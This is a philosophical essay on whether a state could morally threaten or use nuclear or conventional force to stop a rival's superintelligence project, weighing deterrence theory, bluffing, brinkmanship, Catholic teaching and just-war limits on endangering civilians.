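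Kavka thought a bluff was likely to fail if the defender was a poor liar, if the opponent was shrewd and knew the defender well, or if the defender was a group that made its decisions collectively. Most governments make decisions this way. If the prime minister tells her cabinet that she is bluffing, someone may leak it. If she tells nobody, and then falls ill or loses an election, her successor will inherit a threat that he believes is real. McMahan's bluffing head of state doesn't have this problem with a successor, because the voters will decide about deterrence afresh when the leader leaves office, but a real prime minister could not count on such a vote.

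Aldia's bluff would also be easier to expose than a Cold War bluff. A bluffing American president would not have had to reveal the truth until after a nuclear attack on the United States. Borvia could find out by starting a training run. Other governments would see Aldia do nothing and would then have reason to doubt its sincere threats too, such as a threat to bomb the next data centre.

If Borvia did believe the bluff, it would react as it would to a sincere threat, because it wouldn't know that the prime minister had privately resolved not to launch. It might put its own nuclear forces on alert, or try to destroy Aldia's missiles first. So the prime minister may still start a war by bluffing, even though she avoids the risk of ordering a massacre.

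*Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962) asks whether a country may keep its deterrent if giving it up would almost certainly bring immediate disaster, while keeping it is very unlikely to. This is a sympathetic description of the Cold War, but it is too favorable to Aldia. Withdrawing the bluff would not bring immediate disaster, because Borvia's project would take a year and Aldia would probably have other ways to interfere with it.

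### Whose intention counts

The prime minister's bluff, like that of McMahan's head of state, would depend on officers who were sincerely ready to fire. McMahan thinks any real deterrent would need such officers, because an adversary would soon find out if everyone in the chain of command were bluffing. Governments therefore choose officers partly for their willingness to obey the order.

Dworkin replies that these officers intend to obey their superiors, not to retaliate. Obeying means giving up some of their right to think for themselves, but soldiers do that in every army. A commander who is bluffing lies to his subordinates but is not prepared to hurt innocent people, and Dworkin thinks this makes the bluff permissible where a sincere threat would not be.

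This seems too generous to the officers. Aldia has announced which cities it will destroy and why, so the missile crews know what order they are waiting for. A debt collector who will break the legs of anyone his boss names can't say that he only intends to do as he is told. Dworkin also says that people show a conditional intention partly by making sure they will be able to act on it, and missile crews spend much of their working lives doing that. More plausibly, the officers do have a wrongful intention, even if that is not enough to condemn a reliable bluff.

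Whether *Aldia* intends to destroy the cities is a separate question. Kavka suggests that a group intends to do something if it has the means and a plan, and would probably carry out the plan. Its members may privately intend something quite different. He imagines a society in which everyone secretly opposes retaliation but thinks everyone else supports it. If an attack came, enough of them would do their part, because they thought their comrades expected it or that someone else would press the button anyway. Kavka would say that this society intends to retaliate, although none of its members does.

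By this test, Aldia does not intend to attack as long as the prime minister controls the weapons and would refuse to use them. But a cabinet whose members are all privately bluffing could end up like Kavka's society, with each minister planning to vote against an attack and then giving way because the others seemed determined. The longer the threat remains in place, the more likely that someone who means it will take office.

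As McMahan says, no politician could run for office on a promise to bluff, so as far as voters know, supporting the threat means authorising a real attack. He also holds that it is wrong to support a policy that risks wrongdoing in one's name. This implies that the leader may bluff but the citizens may not support her, a result he calls paradoxical. The citizens would also be risking a Borvian attack for a policy that nobody could honestly explain to them. That is a serious wrong in a democracy, though it would be hard to call it decisive if the bluff was likely to prevent human extinction.

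### Keeping the weapons and not deciding

The prime minister could also keep her nuclear weapons and put off deciding whether she would ever use them over an AI project. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist, whatever their owners say or plan. This is called existential deterrence, which refers to the weapons' existence, not to threats to human existence. A government thinking of attacking a nuclear power cannot rule out retaliation, and even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything it could hope to gain.

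Dworkin discusses a version he calls mere possession, in which a country makes clear that it has no definite plans instead of leaving others to guess. He finds this problematic to the extent that it leaves retaliation open. Quinlan (1987), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, accepted deterrence but thought it "flawed in practice and logic" to tolerate having the weapons while condemning virtually every use of them.

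If leaders would in fact retaliate, Kavka did not see why putting off the decision shows better values than making it early. By his test, a country already intends to retaliate if it has the weapons, plans for using them and leaders who probably would. Lewis was readier to separate plans from intentions. The American war plan included "massive attack options" that he thought would be wrong to carry out whatever had happened. He supposed that the planners had simply produced too many options, and he thought the plans helped to deter even if nobody meant to follow them.

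Whatever its moral advantages, staying undecided would probably do little to stop an AI project. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes threats that people take for granted from threats that a government has to make believable. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had needed to work out whether it was worth it. But other governments could not assume that Britain would declare war on Germany for invading Poland. Schelling adds that some threats are "bound to look like bluffs". Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, similarly argues that a country's promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons is less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to that country.

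Nuclear powers have watched one another build larger and larger data centres for years, and hardly anyone has expected a nuclear war to start over one. A training run in Borvia also involves no invasion of any country, so if Aldia says nothing, Borvia has little reason to expect the run to lead to nuclear war.

This might change if Aldia made its fear obvious. Borvia's leaders would only need to believe that Aldia's leaders thought superintelligence would kill everyone, even if they disagreed. If Aldia had closed its own AI laboratories at great cost, Borvia's leaders might wonder what else such a frightened government would do. But they would have much more reason to expect an attack on the data centre than on their cities, because only an attack on the data centre would stop the project. Aldia would therefore have to say something to make them fear for their cities.

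Aldia could make a vague threat, such as saying that it might respond by any means. Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* why such threats are usually weak. A country that says it may act leaves itself free not to, so its rival will consider what it would prefer to do when the time came. Once Borvia had built its system, Aldia would gain nothing by destroying cities, and Borvia could probably work that out.

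### Leaving something to chance

Schelling thought that "we may" could still be a powerful threat if the threatener did not fully control what happened next. If a man in a boat says he will tip it over and drown himself and his companion unless she rows, she won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so hard that it might tip over, she has a good reason to row. Schelling's purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel. Each day it has a known chance of starting a total war, and nobody can switch it off until the enemy gives in.

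In practice, a limited war can serve the same purpose as the box. Governments act on incomplete information, misread warnings, delegate decisions and sometimes panic, so a small war between nuclear powers might become a nuclear one even if both sides try to prevent it. Schelling compares the brink of war to a slope that grows steeper and more slippery, not to a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. A government that goes onto the slope frightens its enemy because both of them might fall.

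A threat to run some risk of war is easier to believe than a threat of all-out war, because the government only has to be willing to take the risk. It also leaves the government a way out if the enemy carries on. After threatening a one in twenty chance of war, it will probably still avoid war, whereas after threatening certain war it would have to start one or back down.

The risk adds up, however. Schelling warns that when a threat is meant to make an enemy stop something, the enemy must be able to comply before the total risk becomes intolerable. If Aldia created a 1% risk of nuclear war each week while it waited for Borvia to abandon a year-long training run, the risk over the year would be about 41%. The enemy may also misjudge the danger. Seibt (2026) suggests that this kind of threat might deter China from attacking Taiwan, but warns that it is precarious because it depends on Chinese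 leaders' calculations and assumptions.

### Bombing a data centre and risking nuclear war

Suppose Aldia instead bombs the data centre with conventional weapons, knowing that Borvia might reply with nuclear ones. Yudkowsky proposed something close to this. Aldia would accept a risk of nuclear war, but it would not necessarily use that risk to frighten anyone, since the bombs would stop the training by destroying the computers.

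The same air raid could also be brinkmanship, if Aldia meant to keep the two countries close to nuclear war until Borvia promised not to rebuild. Dworkin's argument about the two missile-deflecting devices suggests a way to tell brinkmanship from merely accepting a risk of war. A government that relies on danger to civilians has to restore the danger whenever it shrinks, for example by finding new ways to threaten people the enemy has evacuated from its cities. If some invention made it impossible for the fighting to turn nuclear, Aldia would be delighted if it had merely accepted the risk, but would have to find something else for Borvia to fear if it had been relying on brinkmanship.

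The argument from wrongful intention does not directly apply to a government that merely accepts a risk of nuclear war. Aldia intends to destroy a building and does not intend a nuclear war, even conditionally. If the raid would be wrong because it is so dangerous, the principle implies that intending the raid is also wrong. But the danger is what makes it wrong, so appealing to the intention adds nothing to the argument.

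Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing, as a driver who speeds to hospital does, from risking deliberately killing, as a boy who joins a gang does. Aldia would be doing both. The raid might kill people who lived near the data centre, however careful the pilots were. Borvia might also respond by destroying one of Aldia's cities, and the prime minister, under enormous pressure, might then order an attack on one of Borvia's. McMahan compares this kind of risk to that of a person with a violent temper who buys a gun.

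The prime minister could resolve never to attack a city, whatever Borvia did. But she would still need some way to discourage Borvia from using its nuclear weapons, and most governments in her position would rely on nuclear weapons of their own. If she sincerely threatened Borvia's cities to protect Aldia after the raid, she would have the sort of intention that the principle condemns. It would be an ordinary Cold War threat, meant to deter a nuclear attack rather than AI development, but it would still be a threat to massacre civilians. So the principle may condemn the nuclear threat that makes the raid seem safe enough to try, even though it does not condemn the raid itself.

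She might escape this by bluffing, or by threatening only military and economic targets far from cities, a policy Kavka calls Scrupulous Retaliation. He warns that an adversary could respond by moving its most valuable assets into cities. Borvia could do the same with its data centres, which would also make the next raid much harder to justify.

### People who never accepted the danger

A nuclear war between Aldia and Borvia could also kill people far away, through radioactive fallout and through smoke that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Billions of people might be in danger, many of them in countries with no nuclear weapons and no advanced AI projects. McMahan's principle that it is wrong to risk doing wrong explains only part of their possible complaint, because it concerns what Aldia itself might do. If Borvia launched the missiles, Borvia would have committed the massacre, but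 people in third countries could still starve as a result.

Aldia might reply that Borvia could have avoided the war by not retaliating. Schelling describes a legal doctrine under which the party who had the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident is responsible for it, and notes that in strategy it is often an advantage to leave that chance to the other side. The doctrine gives a good reason to blame Borvia's leaders, but it does not allow Aldia to ignore what they were likely to do. If police chase a stolen car past a school and the thief hits a child, the thief is to blame, but the police still had to decide whether catching him was worth the danger.

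Aldia also can't justify itself just by saying that it never aimed at anyone in those other countries. Dworkin admits that his view would allow a country to deflect incoming missiles onto Switzerland, since the Swiss are no more innocent than the civilians of the country that fired them. Most people in Switzerland would want a better justification than the absence of any intent to kill them. Dworkin leaves open whether a country may send back a missile aimed at a city of 80,000 if it will land on the city of eight million from which the enemy fired it.

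Dworkin also thought we would not accept as many deaths from deliberate attacks as we accept from car accidents. Kavka answered that we accept private families, although every year some parents deliberately injure their children and some children grow up to be killers. He was defending deterrent threats, but his answer better supports the air raid. The violence is a side effect of having families, just as a nuclear war would be a side effect of Aldia's stopping the training. A threat against cities, however, works by endangering the people in them.

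Aldia could tell these people, as it could tell the people of Borvia's cities, that the superintelligence would have killed them too. They had not agreed to Borvia's project any more than to Aldia's raid, so their lack of consent is an objection to both and is no reason to think either is worse. But Dworkin doubted that one country could justify endangering another country's people by saying that it was for their own good. He thought this sort of argument required the people affected to have some way to control and limit the power used on their behalf. A treaty signed by most governments, with published rules about when force would be used, would give them some of that control. If Aldia bombed the data centre without consulting anyone, it would be doing what it mainly accuses Borvia of, which is risking billions of other people's lives because it trusts its own estimate of the danger.

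## The US Catholic bishops' judgement of 1983 and later Church teaching

Kavka and most of his critics argued about hypothetical countries, but the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops judged a real arsenal and wanted to give officials, soldiers and voters advice they could act on. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), its long pastoral letter, condemned nearly everything the American government might do with its nuclear weapons, but accepted that the government could keep them for the time being to deter others. Whether those two judgements are consistent matters to anyone who hopes to make a nuclear threat without being willing to carry it out.

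The bishops claimed more authority for some parts of the letter than for others. They presented some statements, such as the immunity of non-combatants, as principles that bind everyone. Other statements applied those principles to the circumstances of 1983, and the bishops thought people of good will could disagree about these, giving a policy of "no first use" as an example. They asked Catholics to take such judgements seriously, but said they were "not binding in conscience".

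### What the bishops ruled out

In paragraph 148 the bishops condemned retaliation that would indiscriminately kill many innocent people who are "in no way responsible for reckless actions of their government". They said this applied even to strikes on enemy cities "after our own have already been struck". They added that no Christian may carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants, so the prohibition covers missile crews as well as presidents.

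If a government may not destroy a rival's cities in retaliation for the destruction of its own, it can hardly do so because the rival has trained a superintelligence.

In paragraph 150, the bishops said they could not think of any situation that would justify deliberately starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", and that states must resist non-nuclear attacks by other means. They were thinking mainly of Europe, where NATO was likely to use small nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders would then probably lose control, use more and more weapons, and hit non-military targets.

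The bishops doubted that the two sides could keep a nuclear war limited, as some strategists believed. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, and whether they could make extremely precise decisions under stress with only fragments of information. They also asked what would prevent computer errors, given the accidents that had already happened in peacetime, and whether even a "limited" war would kill millions of people. The bishops thought it was wrong to take the risk until someone had good answers.

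From paragraph 178 onwards, the bishops moved from discussing the use of nuclear weapons to discussing deterrence. They said it was not morally acceptable "to intend to kill the innocent" as part of a strategy for deterring nuclear war. This is the Wrongful Intentions Principle applied to civilians. The bishops treated it as part of Catholic moral teaching, without the kind of philosophical defence that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez later gave. In the letter's summary, they wrote that people must refuse to intend evil "even to save our own lives or the lives of those we love".

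The bishops then needed to know what the American government intended. Officials assured them that it was not American policy to target the Soviet population as such. If that was true, it dealt with the worry about intention, but the bishops thought a serious problem remained. The American war plan identified 40,000 military targets in the Soviet Union, including 60 in Moscow alone. The officials agreed that a large attack on military targets might kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities.

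The bishops also asked whether an attack would cause deaths out of proportion to anything it could achieve. They thought a strike on a military target in a crowded area could be wrong even if nobody intended to harm civilians. In paragraph 193 they harshly criticised anyone who would defend a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people because they lived near an important target.

Aldia would face the same objection if it used a nuclear weapon against a data centre in the middle of a city of five million. It could truthfully say it was aiming at the computers, but the bishops would say this aim did not make the attack acceptable.

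### The three conditions

Even so, the bishops rejected calls to condemn deterrence altogether. They followed Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence "based on balance" could still be morally acceptable in the conditions of the time, as a step towards disarmament and not as an end in itself. The bishops wanted to prevent nuclear war, but also to protect the independence of nations that a stronger power might otherwise dominate, and they thought a balance of forces could help with both.

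They called their position a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of nuclear deterrence. In paragraph 188 they set out what it required:

- Nuclear deterrence must exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Planning to fight a long nuclear war, or to "prevail" in one, is unacceptable.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter, but must not seek nuclear superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step towards progressive disarmament, and a country should judge every new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

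A nuclear threat against AI development fails the first condition, whether Aldia threatens three cities or a data centre in an empty desert. Training a model is not a use of nuclear weapons, so Aldia would be giving its arsenal a second purpose. Paragraph 150 leads to the same conclusion, because Aldia would have to start a nuclear war to carry out its threat.

Someone defending the threat could point to paragraph 185, where the bishops described the purpose of deterrence slightly more broadly, to include preventing "other actions which could lead directly to a nuclear exchange". Aldia might say that a race to build superintelligence is such an action, because a frightened country may attack before its rival finishes. But Borvia's training run would lead to a nuclear exchange only if somebody responded to it with force, and Aldia is the country proposing to do that. The argument would be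 stronger if Borvia were building a system to find and destroy Aldia's nuclear missiles, which would be a preparation for nuclear war in the ordinary sense. Even then, paragraph 150 would forbid Aldia to use nuclear weapons first.

A defender could also point out that the bishops did not ask NATO to give up its first-use policy immediately. They urged it to move quickly, but accepted that it would need time to build up its conventional defences. They acknowledged that, in the meantime, the danger of a conventional war becoming nuclear helped to deter a Soviet invasion. So the bishops were willing to tolerate, for a while, a nuclear threat against something other than a nuclear attack. Aldia might ask for similar patience while it looked for a better way to stop Borvia.

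But NATO already had this policy, and used it to deter an invasion that its conventional forces might not have been able to stop. Aldia would be introducing a new nuclear threat, against a project that is not an armed attack and that ordinary bombs could probably stop. If the data centre were too deep underground for ordinary bombs to destroy, Aldia's position would be a little closer to NATO's, but the project would still not be an armed attack.

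Aldia might have trouble meeting the condition about superiority, even though it could make the threat with the weapons it already had. A country that plans to use nuclear weapons first has to worry about retaliation, so it has reason to want the ability to destroy most of its rival's missiles at the outset. That takes far more than a country needs to deter a nuclear attack. The bishops opposed certain accurate but vulnerable missiles because they seemed useful mainly for a first strike. If Aldia had no such weapons, Borvia might doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a data centre.

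The threat would also make disarmament harder. If every other nuclear power offered to disarm, Aldia could say it still needed its weapons in case someone began a dangerous training run. Borvia would have a new reason to enlarge its arsenal, and countries without nuclear weapons might want some to protect their data centres.

### A danger to the whole human race

The bishops feared that nuclear war would end the human race, and they did not consider a case in which using nuclear weapons might save it. They quoted a declaration by scientists from around the world, who said that war now endangered "generations yet unborn", and John Paul II's remark at Hiroshima that the whole planet had come under threat. Throughout their letter they treated human survival as a reason against using the weapons, while Aldia would be claiming that it was also a reason for using them.

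This could change the argument about escalation, which depends partly on comparing harms. Suppose Borvia's project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that one nuclear weapon would certainly stop it but would have a 20% chance of starting a war that killed two billion. The expected number of deaths is 800 million if Aldia does nothing and 400 million if it attacks. If the project has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, doing nothing leads to 80 million expected deaths, and attacking is much worse. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, and the bishops stressed that nobody had experience of controlling a nuclear war, so they would probably have distrusted both calculations.

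Still, a Catholic who thought the danger from AI was high enough could disagree with the bishops about first use without rejecting any of their principles. The bishops had given "no first use" as an example of a judgement that depended on circumstances, and a threat of human extinction would be a large change in circumstances. The case for disagreeing would be strongest if Borvia had no nuclear weapons and the target were a remote data centre that nothing else could reach, with hardly anyone living nearby. However, the bishops also worried about breaking the barrier against nuclear use that had held since 1945.

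Their objection to killing innocent people would not change in the same way. In paragraph 104 they wrote that nobody may directly take innocent lives, "regardless of the purpose alleged for doing so". That rules out doing so even to save everyone else. If Aldia sincerely intended to carry out a threat against cities, the threat would therefore remain wrong however likely extinction was. Anyone who cannot accept this has to reject one of the bishops' principles, and can't just say that the bishops were unaware of superintelligence.

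In discussing the just-war criteria, the bishops also said that no state should act as if it had "absolute justice" on its side, and that every state should accept limits on the means it uses. A prime minister who believes she is saving eight billion people may struggle to see why any limit should apply to her. She may be right about the danger, but Borvia's leaders, who expect their system to cure cancer, could feel just as certain about their own cause.

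### Whether the bishops' position is consistent

The bishops asked in paragraph 137, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" Critics complain that the letter never gives a satisfactory answer. The bishops condemned attacks on cities, attacks on military targets that would kill huge numbers of civilians, and any first use of nuclear weapons. That left, at most, small retaliatory strikes on isolated military targets, and the bishops were deeply sceptical even about those. But the Soviet leaders were presumably much more afraid of losing Moscow than a remote airfield. These critics argue that the bishops accepted a deterrent that worked because of an intention they forbade.

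Among critics of the position, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez rejected the deterrent, while Quinlan, a senior British defence official, instead rejected the near-total ban on using the weapons.

The bishops could answer with something like Bundy's existential deterrence. American officials had said that they would not attack the Soviet population as such, but Soviet leaders could never have been sure of that, particularly after a nuclear war had started. This answer works only if the officials told the truth, and it does little to address Kenny's worry about what everyone in the chain of command was ready to do. But it makes the bishops' position more coherent than its critics allow.

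Aldia could not use this answer, because Borvia would hardly fear for its cities unless Aldia threatened them, and that threat would be either sincere or a bluff.

Some strategists objected to the letter for different reasons. Colin Gray, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, found it strategically unsound. In a 1980 article, *Victory Is Possible*, Gray and Keith Payne had argued that the United States needed a plausible plan to win a nuclear war and limit the damage to itself, because an enemy might not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. On this view, the bishops accepted deterrence but rejected the plans that would make it believable.

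The bishops knew this argument and replied that such plans encourage people to think nuclear war can be kept within precise limits. They also worried that a country whose missiles were in danger might be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. Their reply seems good when the aim is only to deter a nuclear attack, since a country that has just lost its cities might retaliate even if retaliation were useless or suicidal. But Gray's argument is harder to dismiss when a country threatens to start the war. Borvia would have good reason to doubt that Aldia would sacrifice its own cities to punish a project that had already succeeded.

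The bishops of the United Methodist Church thought the Catholic bishops had conceded too much. In *In Defense of Creation* (1986), they refused to give deterrence the Church's blessing even as a temporary measure, and complained that people had made an idol of it. But they hoped the nuclear powers would disarm together in stages, and did not ask the United States to disarm immediately and alone. So, like the Catholic bishops, they had to explain what the people in charge of the weapons should intend in the meantime.

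### From conditions to condemnation

The American Catholic bishops returned to the subject in 1993, after the Cold War, in *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace*. They still thought a minimal deterrent might be justified, but only to deter the use of nuclear weapons. They said the United States should commit never to use nuclear weapons first and reject proposals to use them to deter non-nuclear threats. This excludes a nuclear threat against AI development even more clearly than the 1983 letter did.

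Pope Francis went further in November 2017, when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them. In Hiroshima two years later, he called possessing them immoral. He was concerned less with what leaders secretly intend than with the risk of accidents, the suffering the weapons would cause and the climate of fear they create. If even the threat is wrong, Aldia's prime minister cannot escape criticism by bluffing, and a successful bluff would create as much fear as a sincere threat.

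Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, calls the bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence in 1983 "now outdated". A letter from one country's bishops has less authority than an encyclical, which is one of the highest forms of papal teaching. Recent popes have also been much more critical of deterrence. John Paul II had accepted it only "in current conditions", which left his successors free to decide that conditions had changed or that the promised disarmament was not happening.

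Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented in May 2026, is largely about AI. In its fifth chapter, *The Culture of Power and the Civilization of Love*, he warns that technology may make decisions about life and death "more rapid and impersonal". In paragraph 194 he criticises the "widespread yet erroneous belief" that nuclear deterrence is "an indispensable prerequisite for security". Taken by itself, this is a weaker claim than Francis's that possessing the weapons is immoral, because Leo denies only that deterrence is necessary. But Cusimano Love, a consultant to the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, sees no difference between the two popes on this subject, and notes that Leo draws on Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*.

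At the presentation, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". In the encyclical, he explains that this means freeing it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", including the race to build ever more powerful algorithms. He does not want to reject the technology, but he thinks regulation alone is not enough. Supporters of an international ban on superintelligence might find some of this encouraging, but it offers no support for a nuclear threat. Leo wants countries to rely on dialogue and diplomacy, and threatening to destroy a rival's cities to stop its AI development would itself be a very dangerous form of armed competition.

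He sets three requirements for military uses of AI. People must remain accountable for what the systems do, the use of force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and countries must agree on a shared framework to restrain the arms race. The second requirement would rule out an AI system that retaliated automatically if Borvia finished its project and that nobody could call off.

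### The dispute over "outdated"

The encyclical's most controversial sentence is in paragraph 192, where Leo writes that just-war theory "is now outdated" and complains that people have "all too often" used it "to justify any kind of war". But he says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He also says he is reaffirming the point and, as Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) explains, cites *Fratelli Tutti*, where Francis had written that it was now very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

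Some Catholics think Leo has changed the Church's teaching. Providence's *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas, Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026) reads the sentence this way and disagrees with Leo, while *Pope Leo just war theory is outdated* (2026), from the peace movement Pax Christi USA, treats it as a breakthrough after decades of debate. Leo's later comments give this reading some support. A few days afterwards, he told journalists that the notion of a just war "no longer applies", because it dates from a time when nobody could have imagined today's weapons (Roberts, 2026, *Pope moves to clarify when wars are justified*). Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's office for human development, went further and said it was "impossible to justify a war" (National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*).

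Other theologians point out that Leo still uses the theory. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, Tobias Winright finds last resort, proportionality, just cause and non-combatant immunity in the encyclical's discussion of AI weapons. He cites the philosopher Edward Feser, who thinks Leo rejects using these principles to justify wars that are not strictly defensive, but does not reject the principles themselves. In June, as Word on Fire notes, Leo also said that the criteria for a just war "are not present" in Iran, which suggests that he still finds them useful.

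The theologian Anna Rowlands takes a position between these two. In an interview in Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026), she says that Leo has not rejected the theory outright but does not want people to rely on it alone. It can make force too easy to defend, and it needs extra criteria now that machines speed up decisions. She calls the result "just war theory plus".

Feser's interpretation fits the text of the encyclical best. Leo explicitly keeps the right to self-defence, and he could hardly say when defence was legitimate without something like the old criteria. His remark to the journalists sounds more radical, but Cusimano Love points out that a pope's casual remarks do not have the authority of an encyclical. The Church may still change its position. When Leo gathered the world's cardinals in June, several groups proposed going beyond just-war doctrine, according to InfoVaticana's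 *El Consistorio extraordinario centra su primera jornada en la paz* (2026). By November the Church was reviewing the doctrine, and Mathis's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* (2026) described the task as creating a "successor theory".

None of this would make a threat against cities more acceptable. Traditional just-war theory forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and Leo complains that people have used the theory to justify too much violence. The dispute matters more for a conventional strike on a data centre. The *Catechism*, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows military defence only against damage that is "lasting, grave, and certain", and only if all other means have failed, there are serious prospects of success, and fighting will not cause greater evils than it removes. Human extinction would be lasting and grave, and hardly any war could be a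 greater evil. But Aldia could not show that Borvia's system was certain to cause it. Aldia might reply that waiting for certainty would be foolish when everyone could die.

That reply would work less well against Leo's stricter standard. If only self-defence in the strictest sense can justify force, Aldia would first have to explain how it was defending itself against a country that had not attacked it. Cusimano Love reports that Leo does not accept "preventive" attacks as self-defence. Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, told the cardinals in June that just-war arguments do not excuse preventive wars (Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*).

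A treaty might make some difference. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a gathering of the world's Catholic bishops, said that governments keep the right to defend themselves as long as no international authority is strong enough to protect them. The American bishops wanted some form of global authority, and Leo wants an international framework for AI. If most countries, including Borvia, had agreed to ban superintelligence and given an international body the power to enforce the ban, a narrow conventional strike by that body would look less like a preventive war and more like policing. The strike would still have to be a last resort, and would be wrong if it was likely to start a nuclear war that did more harm than the strike prevented.

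## Just-war limits on threatening civilians

Suppose Aldia's threat against Borvia's three largest cities works. Borvia's government cancels the project, and the people in those cities carry on as before. Some never heard of the project or the threat. It is hard at first to say what complaint, if any, the residents have against Aldia, because nobody hurt them and Aldia may have saved their lives.

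Non-combatant immunity is the rule against deliberately attacking people who take no part in fighting. Soldiers may attack one another because each endangers the other, while a baker or a schoolchild endangers nobody and so keeps the ordinary right not to be killed. The rule does not by itself settle whether Aldia wronged the people of the cities it threatened, because Aldia attacked nobody. Anyone who thinks it wronged them has to explain how an attack that never happened could do so.

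### Hostages who lead normal lives

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. He thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it would use the babies as "a mere means for restraining the drivers". A threat against cities similarly puts their people in danger to restrain their leaders.

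The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought this comparison overlooked how little deterrence affects its hostages. Ramsey's babies would probably be traumatised for life. The civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War, to discourage sabotage, knew exactly what was happening to them. But Americans and Russians during the Cold War were "hostages who lead normal lives". Nobody confined or injured them, and most of them hardly noticed the danger. Walzer concluded that one cannot condemn deterrence for anything it does to its hostages.

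Walzer still thought threatening civilians was immoral. He compared it to a police force that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. We would find this repugnant even if the police never had to kill anyone, and Walzer thought it was wrong because the police had committed themselves to murder. This explanation relies on the Wrongful Intentions Principle, so it faces McMahan's objections to that principle. It also misses part of the families' complaint, which is presumably that the police wronged them, not only that the police had bad intentions.

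The danger to civilians explains their complaint better. Suppose the owner of a block of flats, in a dispute with the mayor, wires the basement with explosives and tells her he will blow up the building if she raises his taxes. She doesn't, and the tenants live normally, unaware of the threat. If they found out years later, they would surely think he had wronged them by exposing them to a real chance of death for his own purposes. The fact that they had lived normally in the meantime would be no defence. The philosopher Steven Lee argued along these lines in 1985 that nuclear deterrence is a form of hostage-holding, which puts innocent people at risk without their consent to control somebody else.

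A threat against civilians might wrong them by putting them at risk or by using them as leverage. If the landlord's explosives were fake, he still used the tenants' lives to frighten the mayor, but he never put them in danger. He clearly wronged the mayor. It is less obvious that he wronged the tenants, and if he did, the wrong seems much smaller. So how much a threat wrongs a population probably depends mostly on the danger, and a reliable bluff would wrong them much less than a sincere threat.

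But a threat can also make the people it targets safer. Suppose Borvia's project has a 10% chance of killing everyone in its cities. Aldia's threat reduces that to 2%, but adds a 3% chance that Aldia will destroy the cities itself. The threat therefore lowers the residents' chance of dying from 10% to about 5%. They couldn't complain that Aldia had increased their risk, though they could still object that nobody had asked them.

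Walzer's point about normal lives also fits the Cold War better than it fits AI. People in Chicago and Moscow had decades to get used to the missiles. If Aldia named three cities and set a date, families would leave, businesses would close, and those who could not afford to leave would spend a few months terrified. McMahan thought that even Cold War deterrence already had victims, including people psychologically damaged by fear and people made poorer by heavy government spending on weapons.

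### People with no part in the project

A nuclear threat over an AI project would endanger people who had done nothing, as Cold War threats did. Ordinary people had little to do with the Cold War arsenals. Walzer describes the people whom American missiles would have killed as innocent and "militarily uninvolved", and he thought they knew as little about their own leaders' weapons as Americans knew about American ones.

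A nuclear threat against Borvia would still be harder to justify to its people than the American threat was to Soviet citizens. Soviet citizens could do almost nothing about nuclear weapons, but they knew that both sides had them. Soviet weapons also threatened American cities, which gave Soviet citizens some protection from American weapons. Borvia's people might not know that the project existed, particularly if a company was running it in secret, so they could hardly protest against it or vote it down. The project might also give them no protection, since its purpose might be to sell software.

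The connection between a population and a project can be very loose. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* reports that Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has over 900 data centres in more than 50 countries. If a Borvian company trained its system in a second country, using chips from a third, it would be unclear whose cities Aldia should threaten. Aldia would presumably choose the cities whose loss would most frighten whoever could stop the project. A kidnapper likewise chooses a victim whose family will pay, regardless of whether the victim has done anything wrong.

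Some people in Borvia, including the project's shareholders and perhaps many voters, would know about the project and hope it succeeded. This would not make them combatants. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they "take a direct part in hostilities", which does not include voting for a party that promises superintelligence. McMahan's arguments about liability might cover the engineers, but a threat against a city also threatens its children, who far outnumber them.

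### Double effect and the strike on the facility

A nuclear strike on the facility might also kill children. Those who think it could nevertheless be permissible usually appeal to double effect, a doctrine that goes back to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, it allows an act with a terrible side effect if four things are true:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person doing it intends only the good effect.
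- The harm is not the means of achieving the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Killing the people of a city to punish their government violates just-war limits because their deaths are the means of punishment. If Aldia bombs a data centre, by contrast, the training stops because the computers are destroyed, whether or not anyone lives nearby.

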